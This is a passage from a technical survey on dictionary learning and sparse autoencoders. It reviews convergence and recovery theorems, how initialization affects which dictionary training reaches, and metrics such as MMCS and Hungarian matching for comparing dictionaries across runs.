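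The first version of this theorem was much stronger. In *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning with random initialization*, Chatterji and Bartlett (2017) claimed that their algorithm would converge to the true dictionary from a random start, without the computationally intensive procedures that earlier work had used to find a good one. They drew each entry of the starting dictionary uniformly between −C_b/(2k) and C_b/(2k).

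The required radius in that version was 2C_b/k, twice the largest entry a true atom could have. A starting entry and a true entry could differ by at most 1.5C_b/k, so every random start of this kind fell within it.

A theorem cannot guarantee convergence to the true dictionary from every start within a radius large enough to include a random start. Swapping two atoms of the true dictionary gives another dictionary that generates the same data and meets the same assumptions. The random start would be within the radius of both dictionaries, so the theorem would imply that a single run converges to both. That is impossible, since the two are a fixed distance apart.

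Shivam Garg pointed out an error in the claim, and the 2019 version carries an erratum withdrawing it. The new radius is half the largest permitted entry instead of twice that entry. Chatterji and Bartlett also added a separation condition, which requires any two true atoms to differ by at least 3C_b/(2k) in some entry, whichever signs they have, and each atom to have an entry larger than 3C_b/(4k). A permitted start is therefore close to only one ordering and choice of signs of the true atoms, and a dictionary of zeros is too far away to qualify. The corrected paper dropped "with random initialization" from its title, though the conference's page still has the old one.

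### Starts outside the guarantee

These theorems show that, under their assumptions, a start within the radius is sufficient for convergence. They don't rule out success from a start outside it. Schnass describes using a known radius to decide when a fast local method can take over from a slow method that works from any start.

An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows that the real basin can be much larger than their theorem guarantees. They generated data from 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, with three active in each sample, and used a separate procedure to find a starting dictionary. Its error was 0.56, at least 13,000 times the radius in the theorem, but alternating minimization still reduced the error to 10⁻⁶. They put the error of a random start at about 0.99 and considered the starting procedure crucial to the result.

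It is also unclear whether the signs must be right at every step. Chatterji and Bartlett observe that all the theory seems to rely on this, and they ask whether a different kind of proof could avoid this requirement and give a larger radius.

Other work gives evidence that distant starts can fail. Ruetz and Schnass note that one can construct starts with well-separated atoms from which both of their algorithms converge to a wrong local minimum. *Dictionary learning* (2018) describes wrong solutions where a related thresholding algorithm can settle. These solutions always contain several atoms twice, so they miss other true atoms.

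Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026) report in *Iterative Atom Refinement* that standard MOD with a random start usually failed to recover the true dictionary in their experiments. They also tested a "greedy" version that starts the same way but performs only one iteration of sparse coding before each dictionary update, instead of continuing until the codes converge. A single run of this version quickly recovered most of the atoms, though some could still get trapped in spurious minima. The random start alone therefore doesn't explain the failures of standard MOD.

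The theorems above require every atom to start well, so they don't cover partial recovery. Ruetz and Schnass think a random start is unlikely to meet even their relaxed condition for the whole dictionary. They expect a large subset of the atoms to meet it and converge close to the truth even if the rest do not, but they left the proof to future work. If they are right, two random starts could produce dictionaries that share many correct atoms and differ in the others.

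## How a good start is obtained, and when a random one is enough

The local guarantees for alternating minimization require a starting dictionary close to the true one. Some procedures estimate such a dictionary directly from the data, usually by looking for inputs that share exactly one atom. Other methods don't need a good start, and the simplest of these apply to dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions.

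### Two inputs that share an atom

Arora and colleagues combine their local theorem with a method called pairwise reweighting. It picks two inputs, u and v, and uses them to weight a fresh set of inputs x in the matrix

M = average of ⟨x, u⟩⟨x, v⟩xxᵀ.

Without the weights, M would be the covariance matrix of the data, which measures how much the data vary in each direction. The weights emphasize inputs that overlap with both u and v, so an atom common to u and v stands out. The top singular vector of M, the direction that M stretches most, is the estimate of that atom.

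For example, suppose there are 100 perpendicular atoms and each input uses two of them at random, with coefficients of 1 or −1. If u = a₁ + a₂ and v = a₁ + a₃, the weight on x is (f₁ + f₂)(f₁ + f₃). This contains f₁², which is positive whenever a₁ is active, while the other products have random signs. In terms of the atoms, M has an entry of 0.02 for a₁, which is the probability that an input contains a₁. Its other entries are at most about 0.0002, the probability that an input contains two particular atoms. The top singular vector is within about 0.015 of a₁.

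The singular values, which measure the stretching, show whether the pair was suitable. If u and v share no atom, the largest singular value is only 0.0004. If they share both atoms, two singular values are close to 0.02, and the top singular vector may mix the two atoms. The algorithm therefore keeps an estimate only if the largest singular value is high and the next one is low. It also discards estimates that nearly repeat an earlier one.

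The proof requires incoherent atoms, meaning that no two have an absolute cosine similarity above μ/√m for some modest number μ. Each input can use up to order √m/(μ log³ m) atoms, and the width can be at most a constant multiple of m. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs about n inputs to choose pairs from and nk inputs for the weighted averages. With high probability, every estimated atom is then within order 1/log m of a true one, as the local theorem requires. Arora and colleagues add that the method also works when the width is unknown. *Provably Accurate Double-Sparse Coding* (2017) gives a faster variant that needs fewer inputs when the atoms are themselves mostly zeros.

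The number of samples would be manageable for an SAE, since nk is about 164,000 with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. The limit on active atoms is a much bigger obstacle. For the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, √m is only about 28, which is already below k = 40, and dividing by μ log³ m lowers the limit further.

### Groups of inputs that share an atom

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, start by building a graph that joins two inputs with an edge if their inner product is large in absolute value. When the atoms are incoherent and each input uses few of them, inputs that share no atom have an inner product near zero. Inputs that share one atom have an inner product close to the product of that atom's coefficients in the two inputs, so they get an edge. If they share two atoms, the two contributions can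 cancel.

The algorithm takes two joined inputs and collects all the inputs joined to both. If the original two share just one atom, nearly all of their common neighbours contain it, and most of these neighbours are joined to one another. If the original two share several atoms, some neighbours contain one of these atoms and some contain another, so fewer of the neighbours are joined.

To tell these cases apart, the algorithm divides the neighbours into pairs and accepts the group if edges join more than 61/64 of the pairs. The proof shows that a random pair of neighbours lacks an edge with probability at most 1/64 in the good case and more than 4/64 in the bad one. The top singular vector of an accepted group then estimates the shared atom.

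This takes only about n log n samples, but the 1/64 bound requires at least 1,536k³ atoms, which is more than 1.5 million for k = 10. The estimates also keep some error however many samples there are, because the other atoms in a group slightly tilt its top singular vector. The later paper by Agarwal and colleagues therefore uses the result as a start for alternating minimization. Its guarantee for the two stages together requires on the order of n² samples, up to a logarithmic factor, and allows k to grow no faster than m^(1/9) or n^(1/8). For m = 768, m^(1/9) is about 2.

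Both procedures replace random initial weights with estimates from the data. When their assumptions hold, two runs on different samples start near the same true atoms, so alternating minimization should take them to the same dictionary.

### Square dictionaries need no starting guess

If a dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions and its atoms are linearly independent, the matrix A has an inverse. Each coefficient is then a linear function of the input, fᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ for some vector wᵢ. One can therefore look for vectors w that make ⟨w, x⟩ zero on as many inputs as possible.

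Suppose that, over five inputs, one atom has the coefficients (2, 0, 0, 1, 0) and another has (0, 1, 0, 0, 3). Each list has two nonzero entries, but their sum has four. Mixing the coefficients of different atoms generally makes the result less sparse, so the sparsest lists belong to single atoms.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, search for these lists by minimizing the sum of |⟨w, x⟩| over all inputs x, subject to ⟨w, r⟩ = 1. The constraint excludes w = 0, and r is either one of the inputs or the sum of two. This is a linear program, which is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. The algorithm solves one program for each choice of r and keeps the sparsest linearly independent results.

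The method provably recovers the dictionary from order n² log² n samples when each input uses up to order √n atoms. It fails when inputs use more than order √(n log n) atoms. A modified version needs only order n log n samples, according to *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016). Spielman and colleagues also prove that order n log n random samples are enough to make a square dictionary unique, far fewer than the general uniqueness theorems require.

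The approach doesn't extend to overcomplete dictionaries. With more atoms than dimensions, A has no inverse, and in general no linear function of the input isolates a single coefficient.

### How symmetry can leave no bad minima

*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) studies a nonconvex version of the same search. The goal is to find a unit vector q that minimizes the average of a smooth approximation to |⟨q, x⟩| over the preprocessed data points x.

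Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each input is an atom or its negative, with all four equally likely. The average is then (|q₁| + |q₂|)/2, which equals 0.5 when q is one of these four vectors and rises to 0.71 halfway between two neighboring ones. Descent therefore leads to a true atom, up to sign, from any starting point that isn't exactly halfway.

With three atoms, the average is 0.33 at each atom and 0.47 at the midpoint (1, 1, 0)/√2. Swapping the first two atoms leaves the problem unchanged, so the slope along the arc between them must be zero at the midpoint. The average falls on either side of the midpoint along this arc but rises towards the third atom. The midpoint is therefore a saddle point, which an algorithm can leave by moving downhill. Symmetry creates both the many equivalent solutions and the saddle points between them.

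Symmetry alone doesn't exclude other minima, so the proof needs assumptions about the data. Sun and colleagues assume that each atom is active independently with the same probability, below one third, and has Gaussian coefficients. With enough such samples, there are almost certainly no spurious minima. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (2015) shows that there are exactly two minima per atom, one near the atom and one near its negative. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015) gives a method that uses curvature to escape saddle points and proves that the method reaches a minimum from any start.

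Each run of this method finds one atom. The full procedure then reduces the problem by one dimension and searches for the next. The starting point can determine which atom it finds first, but the final dictionary is the same up to order and sign.

The basins of attraction change if the atoms are not used equally often. If 90% of the inputs in the two-atom example use the first atom, both atoms are still minima, but only starts within about 6° of the first atom or its negative lead to it. These are 7% of random starts, so a single search would usually find the rarer atom.

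### Starts that work without a proof

An experiment on photographs motivated the theory of Sun and colleagues. They cut each image into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and learned a square dictionary with perpendicular atoms by alternating minimization. For each image, the final objective values from 100 random starts differed by less than 0.1%. This is good evidence that the starts led to equally good solutions, but the dictionaries could still have contained different atoms. Comparing the dictionaries directly would have been a stronger test.

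Liang, Fattahi and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning*, prove that a similar algorithm recovers square dictionaries. The proof still requires a start within order 1/log n of the true dictionary, with the error measured over the whole dictionary. For perpendicular atoms, the proof also requires that at most one atom in 144 is active on average, or about five out of 768.

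In practice, Liang and colleagues start from the identity matrix. They begin with a high threshold for keeping coefficients and gradually lower it until the dictionary starts to change. In the run they show, this warm-up brought a five-atom dictionary close enough to the true one to converge rapidly. They leave the proof that the warm-up succeeds to future work.

They also know of no practical implementation of the tailored starting procedures, which they consider hard to use on very large datasets. Agarwal and colleagues did use theirs in their 200-atom experiment, but most SAEs are far larger. Arora and colleagues note that practitioners usually start from random atoms or copy some of the inputs. Both often work, though the authors could not explain why alternating minimization succeeds from a random start.

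### More atoms than dimensions

Barak, Kelner and Steurer developed a method for overcomplete dictionaries that needs no initial estimate. It uses the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large convex approximations to a nonconvex problem. According to Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, the method handles up to order m^(1−γ) active atoms for any fixed γ above zero, but its running time grows rapidly as γ approaches zero. The running time also depends heavily on the accuracy required. Arora and colleagues point out that the method would take exponential time to reach an error of 1/k per atom, which they consider typical of what applications need.

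Novikov and White offer a faster alternative for inputs with many active atoms. Clustering methods work poorly on such inputs because interference hides which atoms two inputs share. If two inputs each use k atoms with random directions and signs, their inner product has about k² interference terms of size 1/√m, which add up to roughly k/√m. For k = 40 and m = 768, this is 1.4, while a shared atom contributes only 1 in magnitude when its coefficients are 1 or −1.

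Their algorithm first estimates the space spanned by all the atoms in an input u. It weights each other input x by ⟨x, u⟩², computes the covariance matrix of the weighted inputs, and removes the part that resembles the ordinary covariance of the data. The k leading eigenvectors of what remains approximately span the space of u's atoms. Intersecting the spaces of several inputs isolates individual atoms, much as in the proof that a dictionary is unique. Further steps recover the active atoms and their signs. After that, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows.

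The theorem allows k to be almost proportional to m, but only in very high dimensions. Its limit on k is of order m/log^(6+η) m for any η above zero, which is less than one atom at m = 768 if the hidden constant is one. In the hardest case, the bound on the number of samples is about m⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For m = 768, that is about 350 billion samples, nearly 700 times the number of activations on which Nelson and colleagues trained their SAEs.

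### How the assumptions compare with real activations

A random start may still succeed on data that violate these theorems' assumptions, but the proofs don't guarantee it. For language models, most of the evidence about whether the assumptions hold comes from trained SAEs, so it may partly reflect how those SAEs were trained.

Nelson and colleagues' measurements on Pythia-160M suggest that most atoms that occur together are close to perpendicular. If two inputs together use 80 atoms of length one, the measured eigenvalue averages of 0.11 to 0.18 correspond to a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.036 for random directions. But incoherence restricts every pair, and they also observed that dictionaries often contain an atom and its near opposite, a pair that violates it.

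The requirement that coefficients average zero is easier to satisfy. Novikov and White point out that subtracting one independent input from another makes the coefficient distribution symmetric. But the difference can contain twice as many active atoms, which makes the limits on k harder to meet.

| Assumption | Role in the theory | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Known width | Sets the number of atoms to recover | The true width is unknown; researchers have trained SAEs with 512 to 16 million latents |
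| Incoherent atoms | Keeps interference small | Typical similarities are low in Pythia-160M SAEs, but near-opposite pairs occur |
| Independently active atoms | Provides inputs that share only one atom | Nested features, such as food and potatoes, can violate it |
| Equally frequent atoms | Provides enough examples of every atom | SAE latents differ in frequency, and some almost never activate |
| Coefficients that average zero | Lets interference cancel | Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients |
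| No noise, or very little | Lets the true dictionary fit the data almost exactly | Nelson and colleagues' SAEs left mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on normalized inputs |

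## Where sparse autoencoder training can settle

Unlike the classical algorithms, an SAE trains its encoder and decoder together, so the encoder's initial weights can also affect the result. They determine which inputs each latent learns from first, because a latent learns from an input only if it is active on that input.

### Near the true dictionary

Early theoretical work simplified the SAE by tying its weights, so that each latent's encoder row is the same vector as its atom. *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) studies a tied ReLU autoencoder trained only on reconstruction error, and assumes non-negative coefficients and nearly perpendicular true atoms. If every learned atom is close enough to its true counterpart and the biases have suitable values, the active latents almost always match the features in the input, and the average gradient is close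 to zero.

That doesn't show that training would move towards the true dictionary, because a plateau also has a gradient close to zero. Rangamani and colleagues therefore plotted the loss along a random line through the true dictionary, in simulations with 100 dimensions and up to 4,096 atoms. The loss fell as the line approached the true dictionary, which suggests a local minimum, but these inputs contained only one or two atoms each. With 256 atoms and about five active, the loss looked flat around the true dictionary. They suspect that the biases, which grow more negative as more atoms are active, had switched off every latent. They left open whether training from a random start would get near the true dictionary.

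Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) proved convergence for a similar tied design in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*. With unlimited data and atoms rescaled to length one, gradient descent reduces the error by a constant factor per step until the error reaches a small floor. As in the theorem of Arora and colleagues, every atom must start within order 1/log m of the true atom it corresponds to, where m is the number of dimensions.

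A ReLU encoder adds a condition on the biases. They must be low enough to silence latents whose features are absent, but high enough to let the others fire. If all k active coefficients equal 1 and each atom is within a distance δ of the truth, the permitted range is

−(1 − δ) + δ√k ≤ bias ≤ −δ√k.

A bias can satisfy both limits only if δ is below about 0.14 for k = 10, or about 0.07 for k = 40. The theorem also requires the cosine similarity between any two true atoms to be at most δ/k, which is about 0.014 at most for k = 10. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of 0.036, so the theorem applies only to much larger spaces or to unusually well-separated atoms.

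### The start selects an activation pattern

Tang and colleagues analyze SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. Their simplified loss considers each true feature on its own:

L = Σ M_d ‖w_d − Aσ(Ew_d)‖².

Here w_d is the direction of feature d, σ is the activation function, and the weight M_d reflects how often the feature occurs alone and how strong it is. The activation pattern specifies which features turn on which latents. While the pattern stays fixed, each active latent's value is linear in its encoder row, so the loss is convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder.

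The random initial weights determine which latent, if any, each feature activates at the start of training. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a TopK SAE with k = 1 has two latents, no biases and random Gaussian encoder weights. Each feature activates the latent with the larger pre-activation (its value before the activation function), provided that value is positive. The two features activate different latents in 28% of starts and the same latent in another 28%. In the remaining 44%, at least one feature activates neither latent and so contributes nothing to the gradient at first.

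Training can move from one pattern to another when a pre-activation crosses zero or one latent overtakes another. The initial pattern therefore influences the final one but doesn't determine it. Tang and colleagues don't prove where gradient descent will end.

### One latent for two features

Their two-feature example shows how training can get stuck. Both features have weight 1. The first latent has the encoder row (1, 1) and the atom (0.5, 0.5), while the second latent's encoder row and atom are all zeros.

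For the input (1, 0), the first latent's value is 1 and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5). The residual is (0.5, −0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The input (0, 1) gets the same reconstruction, so its residual is (−0.5, 0.5) and its squared error is also 0.5. The total loss is 1, although two correct latents would reduce it to zero.

Every gradient is nevertheless zero:

- The two residuals pull the first atom in opposite directions and cancel.
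- Changing the first latent's value wouldn't reduce either error to first order, because both residuals are perpendicular to its atom.
- The second latent is inactive for both inputs, so it receives no gradient.

Small random changes don't free the second latent either, because the SAE keeps only the largest value and the first latent's value is 1. A ReLU SAE can get stuck in the same way if the second latent's encoder row is (−1, −1), which makes its pre-activation negative for both features.

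Tang and colleagues state a much more general theorem, that a trap of this kind exists for every achievable pattern in which each feature activates one latent and some latent responds to several features. This claim is too strong, because they check the encoder's gradient only along the encoder row's own direction.

The theorem no longer holds for the two-feature example if the first feature has weight 2 and the second keeps weight 1. With the encoder row (1, 1), the best atom is now about (0.67, 0.33), but the encoder's gradient is not zero, so gradient descent turns the surviving latent towards the first feature until it responds to that feature alone. The solution is still bad, because the other latent is dead and the second feature is missing from the reconstruction, which leaves the loss at 1.

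### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms

The simplified loss can also be zero when every atom is wrong. For the same two features, take a ReLU SAE with encoder rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) and atoms (1.33, −0.67) and (−0.67, 1.33). The input (1, 0) has the code (1, 0.5), and

1 × (1.33, −0.67) + 0.5 × (−0.67, 1.33) = (1, 0).

The other feature works in the same way. Neither atom matches a true feature, and each input uses two latents when one would be enough. The simplified loss has no L1 penalty, so the extra latent doesn't increase the loss. A TopK SAE with k = 1 couldn't use this solution, because it would have to reconstruct each feature from a single atom.

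This suggests that false solutions become harder to reach as the limit on active latents, k, gets tighter. Tang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, where each input contained about ten features. They counted a feature as recovered if some encoder row had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. Ordinary training recovered every feature at k = 32, despite the false solutions the theory allows, but only 93.9% at k = 64 and 86.7% at k = 128.

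The theory doesn't describe this benchmark well, because its simplified loss accounts only for inputs with exactly one active feature, and only about one in 2,300 of the benchmark's inputs meets that condition. Tang and colleagues list the assumption of extreme sparsity among their limitations.

### Absorbed features and dead latents

Tang and colleagues use activation patterns to explain feature absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to one of the cases it should cover. For example, a latent for dogs might stop firing for Border Collies because another latent now represents that breed. Their argument starts with a latent whose response to every breed is above some threshold. Shrinking its encoder row eventually pushes the weakest response below the threshold, and a new latent can then represent that breed. This proves that an SAE can produce the absorbed pattern, but not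 that training favors it, which would require comparing the losses of the two patterns.

A dead latent, one that is inactive on every input, gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay dead unless a separate mechanism revives it, such as an auxiliary loss or resampling.

### Anchoring some of the latents

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring as a remedy. It reserves some latents for directions the researcher already knows and penalizes the squared distance between those directions and the latents' encoder rows and atoms. They hope that fixing part of the dictionary will rule out false solutions for the rest.

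On the synthetic benchmark, anchoring 100 of the 1,000 true features raised recovery of the others from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK SAEs and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK SAEs. These gains are smaller than the 13-point gain from reducing k from 128 to 32, and at k = 32 there was nothing left for anchoring to improve.

The results for ReLU SAEs are hard to interpret. Recovery was zero both with and without anchoring, but the average similarity between a feature and its closest encoder row rose from 0.205 without anchoring to 0.246 with it. With 16,000 random directions, the average would be about 0.15. In a separate test with the same number of features, the reported recovery for anchored ReLU SAEs is 85.5%, but the reported average similarity is only 0.292. Those two figures can't both be right with a threshold of 0.95, because 85.5% recovery would put the average above 0.8.

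Tang and colleagues also tested anchoring on image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They had no true features for comparison, so they used the average embedding of each image class. Anchoring 30 latents to class averages raised recovery from zero to about 24% in all three SAE designs they tried. Part of this gain may be an artifact, because the averages share whatever is common to all the images, so an atom anchored to one class may also closely match others. The nearly identical scores of the three designs fit this explanation.

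### When the lowest loss belongs to the true dictionary

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyzes which dictionary has the lowest loss, not whether training gets stuck. For tied SAEs with no biases and no L1 penalty, it guarantees that the true dictionary minimizes the loss under extreme sparsity, provided that no two features have a positive inner product. This condition is strict because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy it, which allows no more than 1,536 features in 768 dimensions.

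The paper also states that this solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents, if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Uniqueness fails for a ReLU SAE when the features include two perpendicular pairs of opposites, such as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If all four atoms are rotated by 45°, the input (1, 0) activates the atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each with a coefficient of 0.71, and the reconstruction is exactly (1, 0). The rotated atoms also reconstruct every other input perfectly, as they would at any other angle. Two runs could therefore both reach zero loss with completely different dictionaries. Allowing only one active latent per input would exclude the rotated versions.

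When several features occur together, even the correct dictionary can give the wrong code. The paper's example has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, leaving the input (0.5, 0.2). An SAE whose atoms are exactly these features produces the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This reconstructs the input perfectly, but the second coefficient is 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the third is 0 instead of 0.8.

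In a simulation with 200 features in 20 dimensions, latents responded to fewer features as the features became sparser. This fits the theory's emphasis on sparsity, although the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's geometric condition, which allows only 40 features in 20 dimensions. The paper's remedy is to give less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that mix many features. On Pythia-160M, this raised the latents' automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

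### A method that can start from random weights

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* offers a recovery theorem that doesn't need a start near the truth. Its method, bias adaptation, replaces the sparsity penalty with direct control over how often each latent fires:

1. Start with all biases at zero, and train the other weights on reconstruction error alone.
2. About every 50 steps, measure how often each latent fired and record its largest pre-activation, r.
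3. If a latent fired more often than a target rate, lower its bias by a small multiple of r, but never below −1.
4. If a latent almost never fired, raise its bias by a small multiple of the average r among active latents, but never above zero.

Suppose the target is 1%, and a latent fires on 5% of inputs with r = 0.6. If the multiple is 0.1, its bias falls by 0.06. The latent then stops firing on inputs whose pre-activation was below 0.06, and later adjustments bring its firing rate closer to the target.

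The theorem covers a simplified version in which all latents share one fixed negative bias, the encoder and decoder weights are tied, and the latents' initial directions are uniformly random on the unit sphere. The SAE's output is scaled down almost to zero, so the latents don't affect one another. Each latent then moves towards a weighted sum of the inputs, with the most weight on those that activate it most strongly.

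A latent that starts closer to one feature than to any other fires more often on inputs that contain that feature. Because those inputs share the feature but vary in their other contents, their sum points more strongly towards the feature than the latent did. Repeating the step brings the latent closer still.

The proof assumes random Gaussian feature directions and a small, fixed limit on the number of features per input. It also requires that any two features rarely occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain a given other feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as this share approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

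Three further conditions then guarantee that every feature gets a latent closely aligned with it after a fixed number of steps:

- **Bias range.** The bias must produce a firing rate p well above 1/n but well below both m/n and roughly 1/√n. For 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, the rate must lie between 0.01% and 1%.
- **Feature balance.** No feature can be much rarer than the most common one, and each must have a reasonably large coefficient in some of its inputs.
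- **Width.** The SAE needs enough latents for at least one to start in a favorable direction for each feature.

### Why extra latents help

With more random latents, one is more likely to start unusually close to a given feature. That latent must also be closer to its own feature than to any other, which the proof guarantees when the number of latents is much larger than n³. For 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, n³ is a billion. At that width, the unusually close latent starts with a cosine similarity of about 0.19 to its feature, compared with 0.036 for a typical latent. This is still far from a match, but it is enough for the latent to move towards the right feature. Ruetz and Schnass's relaxed condition for classical algorithms is similar, except that it requires every atom to start well.

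Two seeds would make different latents lucky, but under these conditions both dictionaries would contain all the true features. The theorem doesn't establish where the remaining latents end up, so those could differ between the dictionaries.

The full width condition also depends on the strength of the features. It requires roughly

n(1/p)^(1/h²)

latents, where h is the coefficient that a feature reaches in a non-negligible share of its inputs, after each code has been scaled to length one. If every input contains three equally strong features, h² = 1/3. For n = 384 and p = 1%, the formula gives 384 million latents. With 40 equally strong features per input, it gives 10⁸⁰ latents for every feature. A feature that sometimes dominates its input is much easier to learn. If h = 0.9, about 300 latents per feature are enough.

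The simulations used at most three latents per feature, or about 1,150 for n = 384. The paper attributes this gap to the assumption that latents learn independently. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, the residual no longer contains it, so other latents are less likely to learn it again and fewer are wasted on duplicates.

### How the assumptions compare

The theorems differ most in how they treat initialization. None of them covers a standard SAE, which has separate encoder and decoder weights, learned biases and often dozens of active latents per input.

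| Result | SAE | Start | Main assumptions about the data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rangamani and colleagues | Tied weights, chosen biases | Near the truth | Few active features, nearly perpendicular | Gradient is almost zero; no proof of convergence |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Tied weights, chosen biases | Near the truth | Few active features, nearly perpendicular; unlimited samples | Gradient descent converges close to the truth |
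| Tang and colleagues | Separate weights, no biases | Not considered | Features almost always occur alone | Loss is convex in each part while the activation pattern is fixed |
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | Tied weights, no biases | Not considered | Features almost always occur alone, with no positive inner products | True dictionary has the lowest loss, though others may tie |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | Tied weights, one fixed bias, output near zero | Random | Random directions, balanced frequencies, rare co-occurrence | Every feature gets a latent if the SAE is wide enough |

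### The grouped version on a language model

Real features differ widely in frequency, so one target activation rate won't suit them all. Group Bias Adaptation, the practical version of the method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, divides the latents into groups with different target rates, by default ten groups spaced from 10% down to 0.1%. In simulations where half the features were rarer than the rest, the single-rate method recovered far fewer features once the rare ones occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. The grouped method still found a good number of them when that ratio was below 0.1.

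The paper then compares the grouped method with TopK and L1 training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The SAEs had about 66,000 latents and trained on 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At the same share of active latents, the grouped method's reconstruction error was about the same as TopK's and lower than L1's.

The paper tests consistency by comparing three runs with different seeds on one layer, using the code data. It counts a latent as consistent if both other runs contain a latent with a similar direction. It tests only the top 0.05% (about 33) or 0.3% (about 200) of latents, ranked either by their largest activation or by how far that activation stands out from the latent's usual values, which gives four comparisons.

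The grouped method, which was derived from the recovery theorem, was more consistent than TopK. A simple L1 penalty has no such theorem behind it, but it made the strongest latents more consistent than the grouped method did in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the top 0.05% of latents by largest activation.

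## How agreement between dictionaries is measured

The consistency test in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* requires only that a feature have a similar direction in both other runs. Other researchers pair the atoms of two dictionaries one to one, or compare the inputs on which their latents are active. Two dictionaries can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Nearly all the measures start from the cosine similarity between two atoms,

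cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖‖b‖),

which is 1 for atoms with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular atoms and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores the atoms' lengths, so the arbitrary scale of a dictionary drops out. The measures differ in how they deal with order and sign.

### Three scores for one pair of dictionaries

Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) takes each atom in one dictionary, finds the closest atom in the other, and averages the results:

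MMCS(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ).

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace its use with SAEs to Conjecture's 2022 report, which compared learned dictionaries with ground-truth features and with dictionaries of other sizes.

MMCS is many-to-one, because several atoms can share a closest partner. Hungarian matching allows each atom only one partner and chooses the pairing π with the highest total:

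H(A, B) = (1/n) max_π Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i)).

The measure is named after the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying all n! of them. Song and colleagues proposed the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which uses the same formula but replaces cos with |cos|, so an atom and its negative count as a perfect match.

Here are the cosines for two dictionaries of three atoms each:

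| | b₁ = (1, 0, 0) | b₂ = (0, 0, 1) | b₃ = (0, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| a₃ = (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The highest values in the three rows are 1, 0.8 and 1, so MMCS is 0.93. The closest match for both a₁ and a₂ is b₁, and no feature matches b₃. In the other direction, the highest values in the three columns are 1, 1 and 0, so MMCS is 0.67. Some papers therefore average the two values.

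Under Hungarian matching, pairing the identical atoms leaves a₂ with b₃, for a total of 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4. Pairing a₂ with b₁ and a₁ with b₃ instead raises the total to 1.8. This separates the identical atoms a₁ and b₁, but none of the other five pairings has a higher total, so the score is 1.8/3 = 0.60. PW-MCC counts the −0.6 as 0.6, so the first pairing has the highest total, 2.6, and the score is 0.87. If b₃ were (0, 1, 0), both one-to-one scores would be 0.87.

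PW-MCC can count two latents with opposite atoms as a match, even though neither can replace the other in an SAE without negative coefficients.

On real SAEs, many-to-one and one-to-one matching give nearly the same results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules on SAEs for the language model GPT-2. The two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978, meaning that 97.8% of the latents in either set were in both. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the Hungarian algorithm matches most latents to their nearest neighbour. The more practical difference is computing time, which for Hungarian matching grows with the cube of the width. At a width of 65,536, one PW-MCC calculation took Song and colleagues a few hours.

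### Shared latents and reappearance probability

An average similarity of 0.6 could mean that every atom has a partner at 0.6, or that half the atoms have perfect partners and the rest have partners that are almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose found something close to the second pattern on Pythia-160M, where the matched similarities had two peaks, one for latents with a close counterpart and one for "orphans" whose partner was largely unrelated.

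One method counts shared latents instead of averaging similarities. It runs Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the atoms. A latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. When the two matchings disagreed, the similarities were usually low, so requiring agreement removes few good pairs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this count with two looser measures, the mean maximum cosine and the fraction of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7.

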